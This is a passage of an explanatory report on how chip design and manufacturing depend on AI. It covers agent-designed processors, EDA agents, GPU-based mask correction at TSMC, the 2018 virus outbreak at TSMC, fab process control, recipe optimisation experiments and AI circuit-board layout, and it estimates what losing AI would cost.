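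Frostbite is the most ambitious of the four because the agents also invented the instruction set, the basic commands a processor understands. Their first specification, at 141 pages, contained many physically impossible numbers, and they discarded it after producing a first version of the RTL. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, groups of agents later tried 58 changes, first in a fast software model and then in the circuit design, and kept 37. The agents wrote the new specification in the company's own formal language, which translates into Lean, a proof checker. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports more than 800,000 lines of Lean code for 31 hardware blocks.

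In simulation, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core, which Architect Labs says it cannot name for legal reasons. The figure was 6.02 on the ten programs the agents used for tuning and 3.83 on the 15 they had not seen. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though the comparison with a simple core also favors Frostbite. A proof checker can confirm that a circuit matches its specification, but testing the power estimates requires manufacturing the chip.

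### Agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens

Most chip companies will probably meet design agents through the three firms that dominate EDA software. Cadence sells ChipStack, Synopsys has AgentEngineer and Siemens has the Fuse EDA AI agent. All three follow the same pattern as Design Conductor, in which the agent proposes a step and the company's established engines test it. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collected the speed-up figures that the companies and their customers have published, including these:

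| Source of the figure | Gain | Task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times | One round of RTL validation | A typical five-week loop |
| Synopsys, March | 2 times, up to 5 in some cases | Specification to verified RTL | A team working four to six months |
| Synopsys, July | Up to 50 times | Reaching validated RTL | Its own software without agents |
| Siemens | Over 10 times | Measuring a library of standard circuits | Not given |
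| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10 to 30% | Writing RTL code | Not given |

Each row measures something different. Even Synopsys's two figures for reaching checked RTL differ at least tenfold, because the company changed the comparison and gave a best case the second time. Fujitsu's figure is the smallest and probably the most useful to another company, because it is a customer's own estimate for an ordinary task.

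A large speedup on one task also speeds up the whole project by much less. If validation takes half of a project's time and agents make it 50 times as fast, the project still takes 51% of its former time. The later work of turning RTL into a layout is harder to speed up. Rob Knoth of Cadence said that some layout tools run for days to weeks, and an agent has to wait for them too.

Cadence and Synopsys also rate their agents' autonomy from one to five, but each wrote its own scale. Both claim to have reached level five in some form, but Synopsys still leaves the crucial approvals to human engineers.

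### Designing without the models

If OpenAI's engineers lost their models tomorrow, TSMC could keep making Jalapeño, since the design is finished and the masks exist. The second generation was approaching tape-out in the fall of 2026, and most of the work left at that stage is physical design and final checks, which rely on conventional software. The third generation would be affected most, because engineers still have to write and test most of its RTL.

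They could do that by hand, using the same languages and simulators. If AI raises productivity across a whole 18-month project by Fujitsu's 10 to 30%, losing it would add about two to four months. If AI accounts for the entire gap between Jalapeño's nine months and Ho's old norm, losing it would add nine to 15 months. For a chip like Jalapeño, the delay would probably be closer to the lower range, since other factors also shortened the project. The delay would be longer for a chip started now, because engineers have much stronger models.

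Staffing could make the loss worse. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading chip normally takes hundreds of people, several times the size of OpenAI's team. They expect companies to split a team of 100 into small groups that each take a different chip from idea to layout. If a company organized that way lost its agents, it would have to abandon most of its projects because it would have too few engineers to finish them all by hand.

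Jalapeño's software also depends on AI. OpenAI chose to let software decide where data sits on the chip and when it moves. Searching through the options is tedious for people and easier for a model. The kernels written by AI run 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Without the models, experts could still write kernels for each new language model, but those kernels would run a third to almost a half slower.

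A ban on running general-purpose models would take away the engineers' agents, but it would also remove the reason for making Jalapeño, which only runs such models. The resulting delays would matter mainly for other chips. Altera and Qualcomm, whose products go into far more than AI data centers, were among the first users of Cadence's agent. Their engineers would have to go back to running the same EDA software themselves.

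## TSMC's masks: a computation now done on AI chips

Before TSMC can print a finished chip design, engineers have to work out the pattern for every mask, which is the largest computation in chip manufacturing. TSMC used to do this on tens of thousands of ordinary servers, but in 2024 it began moving the work to Nvidia GPUs.

### Why a mask can't copy the circuit

Light spreads out when it meets a small pattern. A lithography machine forms the image on the wafer without the light that leaves at the widest angles, which carries the finest detail. This hardly matters for large features, but those on leading chips are close to the wavelength of the light or smaller. Older machines use 193-nanometer light to print lines about 40 nanometers wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, about the width of a leading chip's narrowest wires.

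Engineers estimate the narrowest line a machine can print with a short formula:

*width = k × wavelength / NA*

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine collects. It is 0.33 for most EUV machines. A lower k means the engineers are printing closer to the optical limit. For dense lines printed in one exposure, k can't go below 0.25, which limits these machines to lines about 10 nanometers wide. A 14-nanometer line has a k of 0.34, and its image is already badly distorted.

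Square corners print round, and lines come out too short. An isolated line prints thinner than the same line in a dense group. If a line gets too thin, it breaks, and if two lines spread until they touch, they short-circuit. Small errors in focus, which are unavoidable across a wafer, make both faults more likely. With EUV light, the raised pattern on the mask also casts shadows, because the mask is a mirror that the light strikes at an angle.

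### Moving the edges

For about three decades, chipmakers have compensated by distorting the mask in the opposite direction, a method called optical proximity correction (OPC). Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe how it works today. They work at Nvidia and the Belgian research center IMEC. The software cuts the outline of every shape on the mask into short segments, then repeats these steps:

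1. It simulates the pattern that the current mask would print.
2. It measures how far each printed edge would be from where the designer wanted it.
3. It proposes a move for each segment. The size of the move depends on the error and on how strongly the print responds at that spot. If moving the mask edge by 1 nanometer shifts the printed edge by 2, a 2-nanometer error needs a move of about 1.
4. It checks the moves against the rules for what a mask shop can make, such as the smallest gap allowed between two shapes.
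5. It makes the moves that pass, and starts again.

A line that prints too short gets a wider, hammerhead-shaped tip on the mask. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran 16 rounds to produce their finished masks.

The simulation in step 1 takes about half the time on ordinary processors. Its core is this sum:

*I = Σ wₖ |O ⊗ Φₖ|²*

*I* is the brightness at each point on the wafer and *O* is the light leaving the mask. Each Φₖ is a blurring pattern that represents the light source and the optics, and wₖ is its weight. The program slides each blurring pattern across the whole mask (the ⊗ operation), squares the result and adds up the weighted results. It then blurs the image again to account for the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating, and draws the printed edge where the brightness crosses a threshold. Each point can be calculated separately, which suits a GPU.

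Inverse lithography gives the software more freedom than OPC, which can only move existing edges in and out. It starts from the desired print, divides the mask into pixels and adjusts them until the simulated print matches. The best masks have curved shapes that may look little like the circuit, and they tolerate larger focus errors. But the method typically takes about ten times as much computing as OPC. Singh wrote in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* that researchers had known of inverse lithography for two decades but could rarely apply it accurately to a whole chip because the calculation took too long.

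Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, has argued that chipmakers chose straight-edged masks mainly because computers couldn't process curves, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026). Faster computing and a newer type of mask-writing machine are now removing that limit.

### How many chips the work needs

Nvidia (2024) estimates that a typical mask set takes at least 30 million CPU hours, and that the industry uses tens of billions of CPU hours a year. Ten billion CPU hours would keep about 1.1 million CPUs running all year.

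Nvidia is probably counting processor cores, of which a server has dozens. It says that GPUs can take over the work of 40,000 CPU systems, which would provide only 350 million server-hours if they ran all year. With 128 cores each, a common number for the generation of processor in Nvidia's comparison, they would provide 45 billion core-hours, which fits "tens of billions". Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs* also counts in cores, reporting that a single inverse-lithography mask can occupy more than 10,000 of them for days. If Nvidia is counting cores, the 1.1 million CPUs in the example are cores too, and would fit into about 9,000 servers.

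Nvidia announced in 2024 that 350 "H100 systems" can replace 40,000 CPU systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's generative AI tool delivers a radical 60X performance boost for chipmakers* (2024) read this as 350 GPUs. But Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production* pointed out that Nvidia's earlier estimate was 500 DGX H100 systems. Shilov (2023), in *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*, counted 4,000 GPUs in those 500 systems. At eight GPUs per system, 350 systems hold 2,800 GPUs.

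The 2026 paper supports this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that a fab correcting 30 full-size mask layers a day would need 353 systems with the newer H200 GPU instead of 40,690 CPU servers. Each system would draw about 8 kilowatts, which is plausible for eight GPUs but far too much for one.

The number depends on what the fab calculates. Their figure of 353 systems assumes that a neural network helps and that the software corrects each mask only for perfect focus. Correcting for focus errors too makes better masks but takes longer. The other rows in this table scale their figure by the speed-ups they measured over CPUs:

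| Calculation | Speed-up over CPUs | H200 GPUs for 30 layers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 34 times | About 4,700 |
| Physics and neural network | 57 times | About 2,800 |
| Physics only, correcting for focus errors | 14 times | About 11,500 |
| Physics and neural network, correcting for focus errors | 24 times | About 6,700 |

Computing a large fab's masks therefore takes somewhere between 3,000 and 12,000 GPUs. Nvidia sells millions of GPUs a year, so chipmaking uses a tiny share of them.

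### A 60-fold speed-up and a 20% gain

This work runs on GPUs using cuLitho, a library that Nvidia introduced in 2023 with TSMC, ASML and Synopsys. It provides fast versions of the basic operations to existing mask software such as Synopsys's Proteus. In March 2024, Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho into production. In joint tests, the two companies had measured a speed-up of 45 times for curved masks and almost 60 times for straight-edged ones.

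The gain in TSMC's own production is much smaller. In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) put it at the 20 to 50% mentioned earlier, at the same cost of ownership.

One reason for the difference is that the speed-up figures compare only running times, and GPU systems cost much more than CPU servers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that a 57-fold speed-up makes each layer only 5.7 times cheaper, counting computing costs alone. Including licenses, staff and the rest of the data center would reduce the cost advantage further.

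Another is that a GPU doesn't speed up everything. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the limit in 1967:

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the running time that the new hardware speeds up, and *s* is how much faster that part becomes. If simulation takes half the time, even an infinitely fast simulation only doubles the overall speed. If GPUs make 90% of the work 40 times faster, the whole job runs about eight times faster. For this reason, Nvidia moved nearly every step of OPC to the GPU, including the geometry, which suits GPUs badly. But a chipmaker's own procedure may contain steps that still run on CPUs. Synopsys measured speedups of up to 40 times for individual functions and just over 15 times for a complete inverse-lithography procedure.

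TSMC may also have used some of the speed-up to make better masks. Correcting for focus errors reduces the physics-only speed-up from 34 times to 14 but increases the number of working chips. In IMEC's tests on real wafers, masks with this correction printed properly over a focus range of 80 nanometers, compared with 59 for the CPU-made masks, which lacked the correction because it would have taken too long on CPUs. At perfect focus, the two sets printed about equally well.

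Four industry specialists also discussed the practical drawbacks of GPUs in Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating The GPU Revolution*. Youping Zhang of ASML's Brion division said that different GPU generations may give slightly different results for the same calculation, which is a problem when engineers need reproducible masks. Kostas Adam of Synopsys said that a tenfold speed-up from GPUs is worthless if ten times as many CPUs would be cheaper.

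Nvidia hasn't broken down TSMC's figure, so we can't tell how much each of these contributes. The 20 to 50% is still the better guide to what TSMC would lose, because it comes from a factory's production work, while the larger numbers come from tests by a company that sells the GPUs. If TSMC had enough CPUs, going back to them might raise the cost of the same masks by 20 to 50%, or at worst double the waiting time.

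### What the neural network does

The machine-learning part, which Nvidia calls "generative AI", is a model that handles only masks. For each piece of a chip, it receives the intended pattern, a simulated image of the light, and a map of how that image would change if the mask changed. From these it predicts what the finished mask will look like.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained the network on masks that the ordinary loop had already corrected. Training penalized it for differing from the finished mask, for producing shapes that a second network could tell apart from real ones, and for predicting a mask that would print the wrong pattern.

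The software converts the prediction into starting moves for the edge segments, which the physics loop then refines. Since the starting point is close, the loop needs half as many rounds, and the whole job runs 1.7 times faster. The loop also has a chance to correct the network's mistakes before the mask is made. In a check of 192 million shapes, the results were as accurate as those from physics alone and broke no mask rules.

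It is unclear whether TSMC uses the network in production. If it does and had to stop, it could run the same loop from the old starting point and get the same quality, but it would need about 70% more GPU time at the speeds in the 2026 test.

The network could also help if TSMC lost its GPUs. Fewer rounds would save time on CPUs too, and Fujimura pointed out in the same discussion that trained networks can run on many kinds of hardware. If the rules allowed narrow models but not accelerators, TSMC might need little more than half the CPU servers it would need without the network. Training a new network for each printing process would be harder, because training typically relies on GPUs.

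Machine learning may become harder to remove from mask-making for the next generation of EUV machines, which use a larger numerical aperture. Semiconductor Engineering's *Exploring The Frontiers Of Lithography And Patterning* (2026) describes work at Synopsys on printing lines 9 nanometers wide, where the simulation has to predict the width to within 1 nanometer. The physics models weren't accurate enough, so the team added a neural network to meet that requirement. Without it, the masks would be less accurate, even with more computing time.

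### Making masks without GPUs

If TSMC's GPUs were switched off, its existing masks would still work. But TSMC might have trouble changing its manufacturing process, because many changes require a new round of OPC.

New designs would have to wait or go back to CPUs. Going back is possible because the older software exists. Shilov noted in 2023 that mask shops were using CPUs for 7, 5 and 3-nanometer chips. The H100 went on sale before cuLitho existed, so its masks must have been calculated on CPUs. Yalin Xiong of the inspection company KLA said that most of this kind of processing can run on a CPU, and that the attraction of GPUs is lower cost.

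The delay could be small for any one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that processing a mask took two weeks on CPUs and one eight-hour shift with cuLitho, according to AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC Spring 2023 Keynote Live Blog* (2023). Two extra weeks would hardly matter in a project that takes well over a year, as long as TSMC had enough servers to process many masks at once.

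If TSMC had kept only a tenth of the 40,000 servers, it could correct three of the 30 layers a day in Nvidia's example. After 90 days, the backlog would be about 2,400 layers, equal to the full mask sets for 27 chip designs like the H100, which needs 89 masks. TSMC would have to choose which customers to serve first.

It isn't publicly known whether TSMC has kept the old servers. Buying new ones would have been slow in 2026. In May, Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reported that delivery times for server CPUs had grown from one or two weeks to between eight and twelve weeks for AMD's and up to six months for some of Intel's. In July, Lee's *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (2026) reported that the server maker Inventec had warned that shortages would worsen. James's *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026) covered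 a report that prices in China had risen by over 40%. TSMC would be better placed than most buyers because it manufactures AMD's server processors. But it would also need room for about 1,400 racks and 38 megawatts of power, compared with 118 racks and 3 megawatts for the GPUs.

However, AI caused much of this shortage, because the software that agents run uses CPUs. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in April that data centers had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four. A worldwide shutdown of accelerators would therefore leave many CPUs idle. Forty thousand servers with two processors each need 80,000 CPUs, about as many as now accompany 320,000 GPUs. TSMC could rent that many if the authorities let AI servers run without their accelerators and TSMC's customers agreed to have their designs processed elsewhere. TSMC would have a harder time if it alone lost its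 GPUs, because it would be competing with AI companies for scarce CPUs.

The fallback is also getting worse with each chip generation. TSMC's 2024 annual report said it was improving curved mask patterns for A14, a process planned to follow its 2-nanometer one. If every mask needed inverse lithography, at ten times the computing of OPC, the work would take 400,000 servers instead of 40,000. This is an upper limit, because chipmakers would probably use it only for the most difficult layers. Siemens' *Curvilinear MRC with GPU-native Calibre* warns that CPUs increasingly can't keep up with curved masks, although Siemens sells the GPU alternative. TSMC could go back to straight-edged masks for such a process, but it would have to accept more faulty chips or redesign the circuits to be easier to print.

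An exemption for mask-making would avoid most of this. The estimated 3,000 to 12,000 GPUs are few by industry standards, but a cluster of that size is large enough to raise Scher and Thiergart's concern about covert training. TSMC would have to let inspectors check the cluster without revealing its customers' designs.

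## TSMC's 2018 virus outbreak: a factory without its computers

Once the masks are ready, production moves into the fab, where computers make nearly all the routine decisions. In August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's computers and stopped much of its production for up to three days, showing what a chipmaker loses when its computers fail. TSMC has since added machine learning to its fabs, but losing that alone would do much less damage.

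### How a fab runs

Wafers travel through a fab in lots of 25. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by someone who works in a less advanced fab, follows one lot. Software called the manufacturing execution system stores the lot's full list of steps. When the lot is ready for a furnace and one is free, the system sends it there. Vehicles on rails under the ceiling carry the lot in a sealed box, and robots load it into the furnace.

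Before the furnace starts, software checks that the machine can take the job and that its recent test wafers had the right thickness and no stray particles. It also checks that the fab has approved the machine for this product and that the settings match a stored list. Then it loads the recipe, the instructions for that step. A person choosing the recipe by hand could easily confuse A1B2C3D4E5 with AIB2C3D4E5.

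If a measurement after processing is out of range, the system holds the lot. In a well-automated fab, it then has the wafers measured again, which takes about two hours, or about four if a worker has to do it. Measurements can also change the lot's next step. If a film comes out too thick, the next machine can etch it for longer. For delicate steps, the system may send three wafers ahead, measure them, and adjust the recipe for the other 22.

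Lots at different stages of production often need the same machine at once, because wafers return to the lithography machines for every mask. Dispatching rules determine which lot goes next, for example based on how urgent the order is.

A fab has hundreds or thousands of lots in progress at once. The essay estimates that 1,000 machines, each reporting 250 signals once a second, would produce about 1,000 terabytes of data a year. No staff could manage this many lots and this much data by hand.

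### Correcting a recipe with numbers

Machines drift. Parts wear out and residue builds up, so the same recipe gives slightly different results from one week to the next. Fabs deal with this through run-to-run control, in which software compares each result with the target and adjusts the recipe for the next run. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, describe the most widely used method. It assumes a simple relationship:

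*result = b × setting + offset*

Here *b* is how strongly the setting affects the result, and the offset covers everything else, including drift. After each run, the software updates its estimate of the offset and calculates a new setting:

*new offset = w × (measured result − b × setting) + (1 − w) × old offset*

*next setting = (target − new offset) / b*

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest measurement counts.

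Suppose an etching machine removes 2 nanometers per second and must cut a trench 100 nanometers deep, so the recipe runs for 50 seconds. Then the machine drifts and cuts 4 nanometers too deep. The first affected wafer measures 104 nanometers. With a weight of 0.3, the software raises its estimate of the offset from 0 to 1.2 nanometers and shortens the next etch to 49.4 seconds. That wafer measures 102.8 nanometers, and the one after it about 102. Each correction shrinks the error by 30%, so about 0.2 nanometers remain after eight corrections.

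A weight of 1 would remove the whole error at once, but measurements are inexact too, so the controller would keep correcting errors that didn't exist. Sonderman and Spanos, in *Advanced Process Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, put the tolerance for a 65-nanometer feature at about 5 nanometers either way, at a time when measurements were often good only to about 2 nanometers. Measurements can also arrive late, after the machine has processed several more wafers, and Ai and colleagues show that these delays can make the corrections unstable.

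In a test on lithography with simulated drift, *Tensor-based process control and monitoring for semiconductor manufacturing with unstable disturbances* (2024) found that errors were about 60% smaller with a controller of this type than with none. The controller's arithmetic could be done on a pocket calculator and doesn't need an AI chip.

### Automated control at AMD

AMD, which used to have its own fabs, was an early user of this kind of control. A processor's speed depends heavily on the width of its transistors' gates. If the gates are too wide, the chip is too slow to sell, and if they are too narrow, the chip leaks current and has to be scrapped. A paper published by SPIE, an optics society, describes how AMD's Fab 25 in Austin built an automatic controller for gate width, which became critical to making its K6 processor. According to Sonderman and Spanos, the controller made transistors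 more uniform in 1998, so AMD could push the process closer to its limits without producing more bad chips.

AMD then added automatic fault detection. During one heating step, for example, software checked that the temperature stayed within 1.5 degrees of the expected curve, and it caught a machine with one zone 14 degrees too hot. By 2004, the system included more than 250 technologies, according to *AMD Launches Two New APM Innovation Centers For 300mm Technology* (2004). Chip History's *Tom Sonderman on Automated Precision Manufacturing* describes its three parts as process control, production scheduling and yield management. (Yield is the share of chips that work.)

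Hutcheson (2025), in *AI in the Semiconductor Industry*, calls this the first "agentic AI" to run a whole fab. He also treats it as a natural experiment, because AMD's head of manufacturing kept computers out of another of the company's fabs. AMD soon closed its production fabs in Silicon Valley because Austin alone was making more than all of them together. The fabs presumably also differed in age and equipment, so computers may not explain the whole difference in output. The system relied on feedback loops, which "agentic AI" overstates, so the comparison is better evidence for automation than for AI.

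AMD later installed parts of the system at a Chartered Semiconductor fab in Singapore. *Foundry implementation of advanced automated decision-making* (Semiconductor Digest, 2006), by two AMD engineers, reports that the installation took about nine months and thousands of hours of work, and cut exposure errors in lithography nearly sixfold. So the fab had managed to run without AMD's controllers, though much less precisely. Today's chips leave far less room for error, and a company that had to rebuild its control software could need many months.

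### The outbreak

On the evening of Friday, August 3, 2018, TSMC staff were installing software on a new machine. They were supposed to scan it for viruses in isolation first, but they connected it to the company's network without doing so. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world the year before. The virus moved through the network to production machines in other plants and to the systems that transport wafers.

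Production stopped even though TSMC received no ransom demand and the virus encrypted none of its data, according to Chen, who covered the company's press conference for the *Taipei Times*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had tens of thousands of machines, some of them running Windows 7. Updating the machines was difficult because they had to be idle and their suppliers had to help. Viruses had hit TSMC before, but this was the first to affect production lines, its finance chief, Lora Ho, told Bloomberg (Fortune, *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus*, 2018).

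TSMC had no older method to return to, so it had to restore the computers. By 2 p.m. on Sunday, it had recovered about 80% of the affected machines (TSMC, 2018). The rest were back on Monday, August 6. The 7-nanometer fabs, then its most advanced, took longest.

On Sunday, TSMC forecast that the outbreak would cost about 3% of the quarter's revenue and one percentage point of gross margin. The next day it lowered the revenue figure to 2%. In October, TSMC (2018) still put the effect at about 2%, but Ho said the company had made up about 75% of the affected shipments before the quarter ended. In the end, TSMC booked a loss of NT$2.596 billion (about $85 million), or 1% of its revenue for the quarter.

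Two percent of a 92-day quarter is 1.8 days of sales, about what one would expect if much of the company stood still from Friday night until sometime on Sunday. The outbreak cost little because it was short. If the computers had stayed down for a quarter, TSMC would have lost roughly the whole quarter's output. For comparison, a batch of bad photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafers, cost TSMC an estimated NT$6.1 billion five months later.

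The virus disabled ordinary PCs that control machines, and those PCs would stay on under any proposal to halt AI. The outbreak shows that a fab can't work without computers, but it isn't evidence about whether a fab depends on AI.

### Machine learning in today's fabs

TSMC now uses machine learning in several parts of its fabs, and each use has an older alternative that still works, at least in part.

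One is sorting defects, which helps engineers work out which machine caused them. Nvidia said in June 2026 that TSMC's newer image-recognition models need less relabeling and retraining, so a ban on training would harm them more slowly than earlier models. Without any model, people would have to sort the inspection images by hand and could probably check only a sample.

Another is virtual metrology, which predicts measurements instead of taking them. Measuring is slow, so fabs usually measure only some of the wafers. A model estimates the film thickness or etch depth of the others from the sensor readings of the machine that processed them. The run-to-run controller can then adjust after every wafer without waiting for a measurement. Early models were simple regressions. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) describes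 the move to deep learning, which is better at capturing complicated relationships between the readings and the result.

These models don't replace measuring machines. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists their two main weaknesses: the process drifts away from the data they were trained on, and fabs have few real measurements for retraining them. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) notes that models built for one chamber or product often work poorly on others. A fab that lost these models could measure more wafers, but that would slow production.

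TSMC uses related models for process control. If it lost the GPUs that do its scheduling, it could fall back on dispatching rules, which run on ordinary computers. AMD was scheduling its production by computer in the early 2000s. TSMC is also exploring FabTwin, a virtual copy of a fab, for testing machine layouts before installing anything.

Nvidia gave figures for the gains in mask calculation and chemistry simulation, but described the gains in process control and scheduling only as "significant" and "notable". The missing figures may be confidential, or they may be unimpressive, since Nvidia would have liked to publish large ones.

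If TSMC lost all its machine learning, its machines would keep running. Over the following quarter, wafers would probably vary more and the share of working chips would fall, especially on the newest processes, where tolerances are tightest. Shutting down only general-purpose models would matter even less. Hutcheson wrote in June 2025 that fabs were just starting to use models like those behind ChatGPT, and that it was hard to find anyone replacing engineers with AI.

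### Engineers against algorithms

Engineers spend much of their time developing new steps, and stronger AI could change this work the most. An etching recipe sets the pressure, electrical power, gas flows, temperature and more. There may be trillions of possible combinations, but each test costs over $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and microscope work, so engineers typically try only about a hundred.

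Researchers at Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines, tested whether algorithms could do this more cheaply. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned the job into a game in which players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole on a simulated machine with 11 settings. For each recipe, they received six measurements and a picture of the hole's cross-section. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch. Only about one in 35,000 randomly chosen recipes met the target.

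Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people with no experience played. The winner, one of the senior engineers, reached the target for $105,000, which paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches. The junior engineers spent about twice as much as the senior ones to make the same progress.

The computer players were three versions of Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They began with 32 random recipes and then tried one at a time. Each version played 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the failed attempts continue until it reached the target, at a cost of $739,000.

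The best results came from combining the engineer and the algorithm. The winning engineer made the early progress, then gave the algorithm the data and a narrower range of settings. Handing over too early usually cost more than having the engineer work alone, while handing over too late meant spending money on fine-tuning that the algorithm did better. With the best timing and algorithm, the median cost was $52,000.

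The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. Each of their recipes cost $2,000 because it was tested singly, while the engineers averaged four to a batch and paid $1,250 per recipe. But even at the engineers' price, the $739,000 attempt would have cost about $474,000. The algorithms' lack of chemistry knowledge was a bigger handicap, and they also couldn't use the pictures.

General-purpose models do have knowledge of chemistry. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by alternating two gases. The agents had to work out how long to supply each gas, starting with no data on the process. They reported success in 199 of 200 attempts, usually after 5 to 26 experiments, but their answers varied a lot and some were poor. When GPT-5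 started from a bad guess on a slow process, its settings produced only 86% of the full film growth on average. The problem was much easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of 11, but both models are more than a year old. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives similar agents the harder job of writing recipes for mask correction.

Narrow methods have improved too. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, by Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), including one of the Lam researchers, describes a method that uses two networks. The team first trained a small network to imitate a simulated etching machine. They trained a second network to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe, then corrected it against the simulated machine. The method found a suitable recipe in five rounds, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for the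 engineer. But the five rounds don't include the data used to train the imitation, and the point of Lam's game was to avoid the cost of that data.

All of these tests were simulations, and Lam is still investing in physical experiments. It plans to spend $3 billion over five years on its laboratories, which already support more than a million experiments a year, according to Electronics360's *Semiconductor Equipment*. The company says sharing tools and data between laboratories has made process development up to 2.5 times faster.

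### How much faster could AI make chip production?

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States estimated that an AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would make chip production grow only 20 to 30% faster over the next two to three years. Capacity for the most advanced chips would then grow by about 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%. The engineer is fairly confident about what holds production back but calls the estimate a guess.

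The argument is that fabs are held back by things that thinking can't speed up. Suppliers can't quickly build more lithography machines. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. A wafer spends months in the fab, so engineers must wait to learn whether a change has worked. Simulations can't yet predict how thousands of steps will interact. Humanoid robots wouldn't help much either, because fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs.

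The construction figures roughly support the estimate. Building a fab takes about 18 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and the engineer thinks AI could save three to six months, or about a sixth of the time. If every expansion took a sixth less time, capacity would grow about 20% faster. But the machines would also have to arrive sooner, which the engineer doubts. Over three years, the estimated boost would add only 8 to 11% to capacity.

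The estimate is less convincing for the number of working chips on each wafer. If a new process has a yield of 70%, raising it to 85% gives 21% more working chips from the same machines, about twice the three-year boost. AMD's engineers wrote in 2006 that the company had cut the time to reach a mature yield by up to 80% in three years, with much simpler software than today's. AI could also let engineers do more during each wait. Joseph Ervin of Lam Research described simulated wafers at SEMICON West that let engineers work on several causes of defects at once instead of one after another, according to Semiconductor Engineering. These gains would come mostly from new processes, since mature ones already have high yields, and a fab can make the gains only once per process.

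Total output is also a poor guide to the supply of AI chips. Accelerators take up only a small share of advanced logic production, so fabs could make several times as many by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit the increase before fab capacity did.

The estimate also doesn't show what fabs would lose without the AI they have now, because its baseline of 14% growth already includes the narrow models that sort defects and keep the machines steady. A ban on more capable AI would remove only the extra growth, while a ban on all machine learning would also reduce the baseline.

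## Circuit boards laid out by AI, and what they are made of

Manufacturers solder a packaged accelerator to a printed circuit board, which supplies its power and carries data to and from it. The board is a stack of thin copper layers separated by insulation, usually glass cloth soaked in resin. Manufacturers etch some layers into narrow wires called traces and leave others as nearly solid sheets that carry power. Copper-lined holes called vias connect the layers.

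AI software can now lay out simple boards in days instead of months, but AI servers hardly depend on it yet. They depend far more on two materials, a glass cloth and an insulating film, each made mostly by one Japanese company.

### Why the layout is hard

In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe the main board in Nvidia's Rubin servers, which holds two GPUs and a CPU and draws about 4,800 watts. Power reaches the board at 50 volts. At 12 volts, the same power would need 400 amperes instead of 96, and the wiring would lose 17 times as much power, because losses rise with the square of the current.

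The chips run at about 1 volt, so the current must become very large before it reaches them. Nvidia's older H100 takes at least 700 watts at 0.85 volts, which is over 800 amperes. At that current, a path with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm would lose nearly all of the voltage. According to I-Connect007's *Micro-ohm Power Delivery Network for AI-driven GPUs*, designers have to keep the resistance well below that, while ordinary fast boards reach several thousandths of an ohm. This requires thick, unbroken copper sheets, which on many boards now take up more layers than the signals do.

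A fast signal usually travels on a pair of traces, which must match in length so that both halves arrive together. Traces that run too close together interfere with each other. Rough copper and the insulation absorb part of the signal, and every via reflects some of it. Rubin's cableless compute trays make signal routing harder because some signals must cross about 500 millimeters of board at 64 billion bits per second.

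The layout also has to carry heat away from the chips and leave room for cooling plates. These requirements compete for the same space, since a wider power area leaves less room for traces.

### A computer laid out by software

Quilter, a startup in Los Angeles, sells software that places components and draws the traces between them. Quilter's *Project Speedrun* describes the company's showcase from late 2025, a working Linux computer with 843 components and 5,141 pins (the contacts that the traces connect) on two eight-layer boards. One board is a small module with the processor and memory. The other, the baseboard, holds connectors such as Ethernet and USB.

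Professional designers quoted 428 hours for the layout, and Quilter's engineer spent 38.5. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the computer started Linux at the first attempt and that several copies behaved the same way. All of these figures come from the company, but anyone can inspect the layouts because Quilter has published the design files, including the software's raw output.

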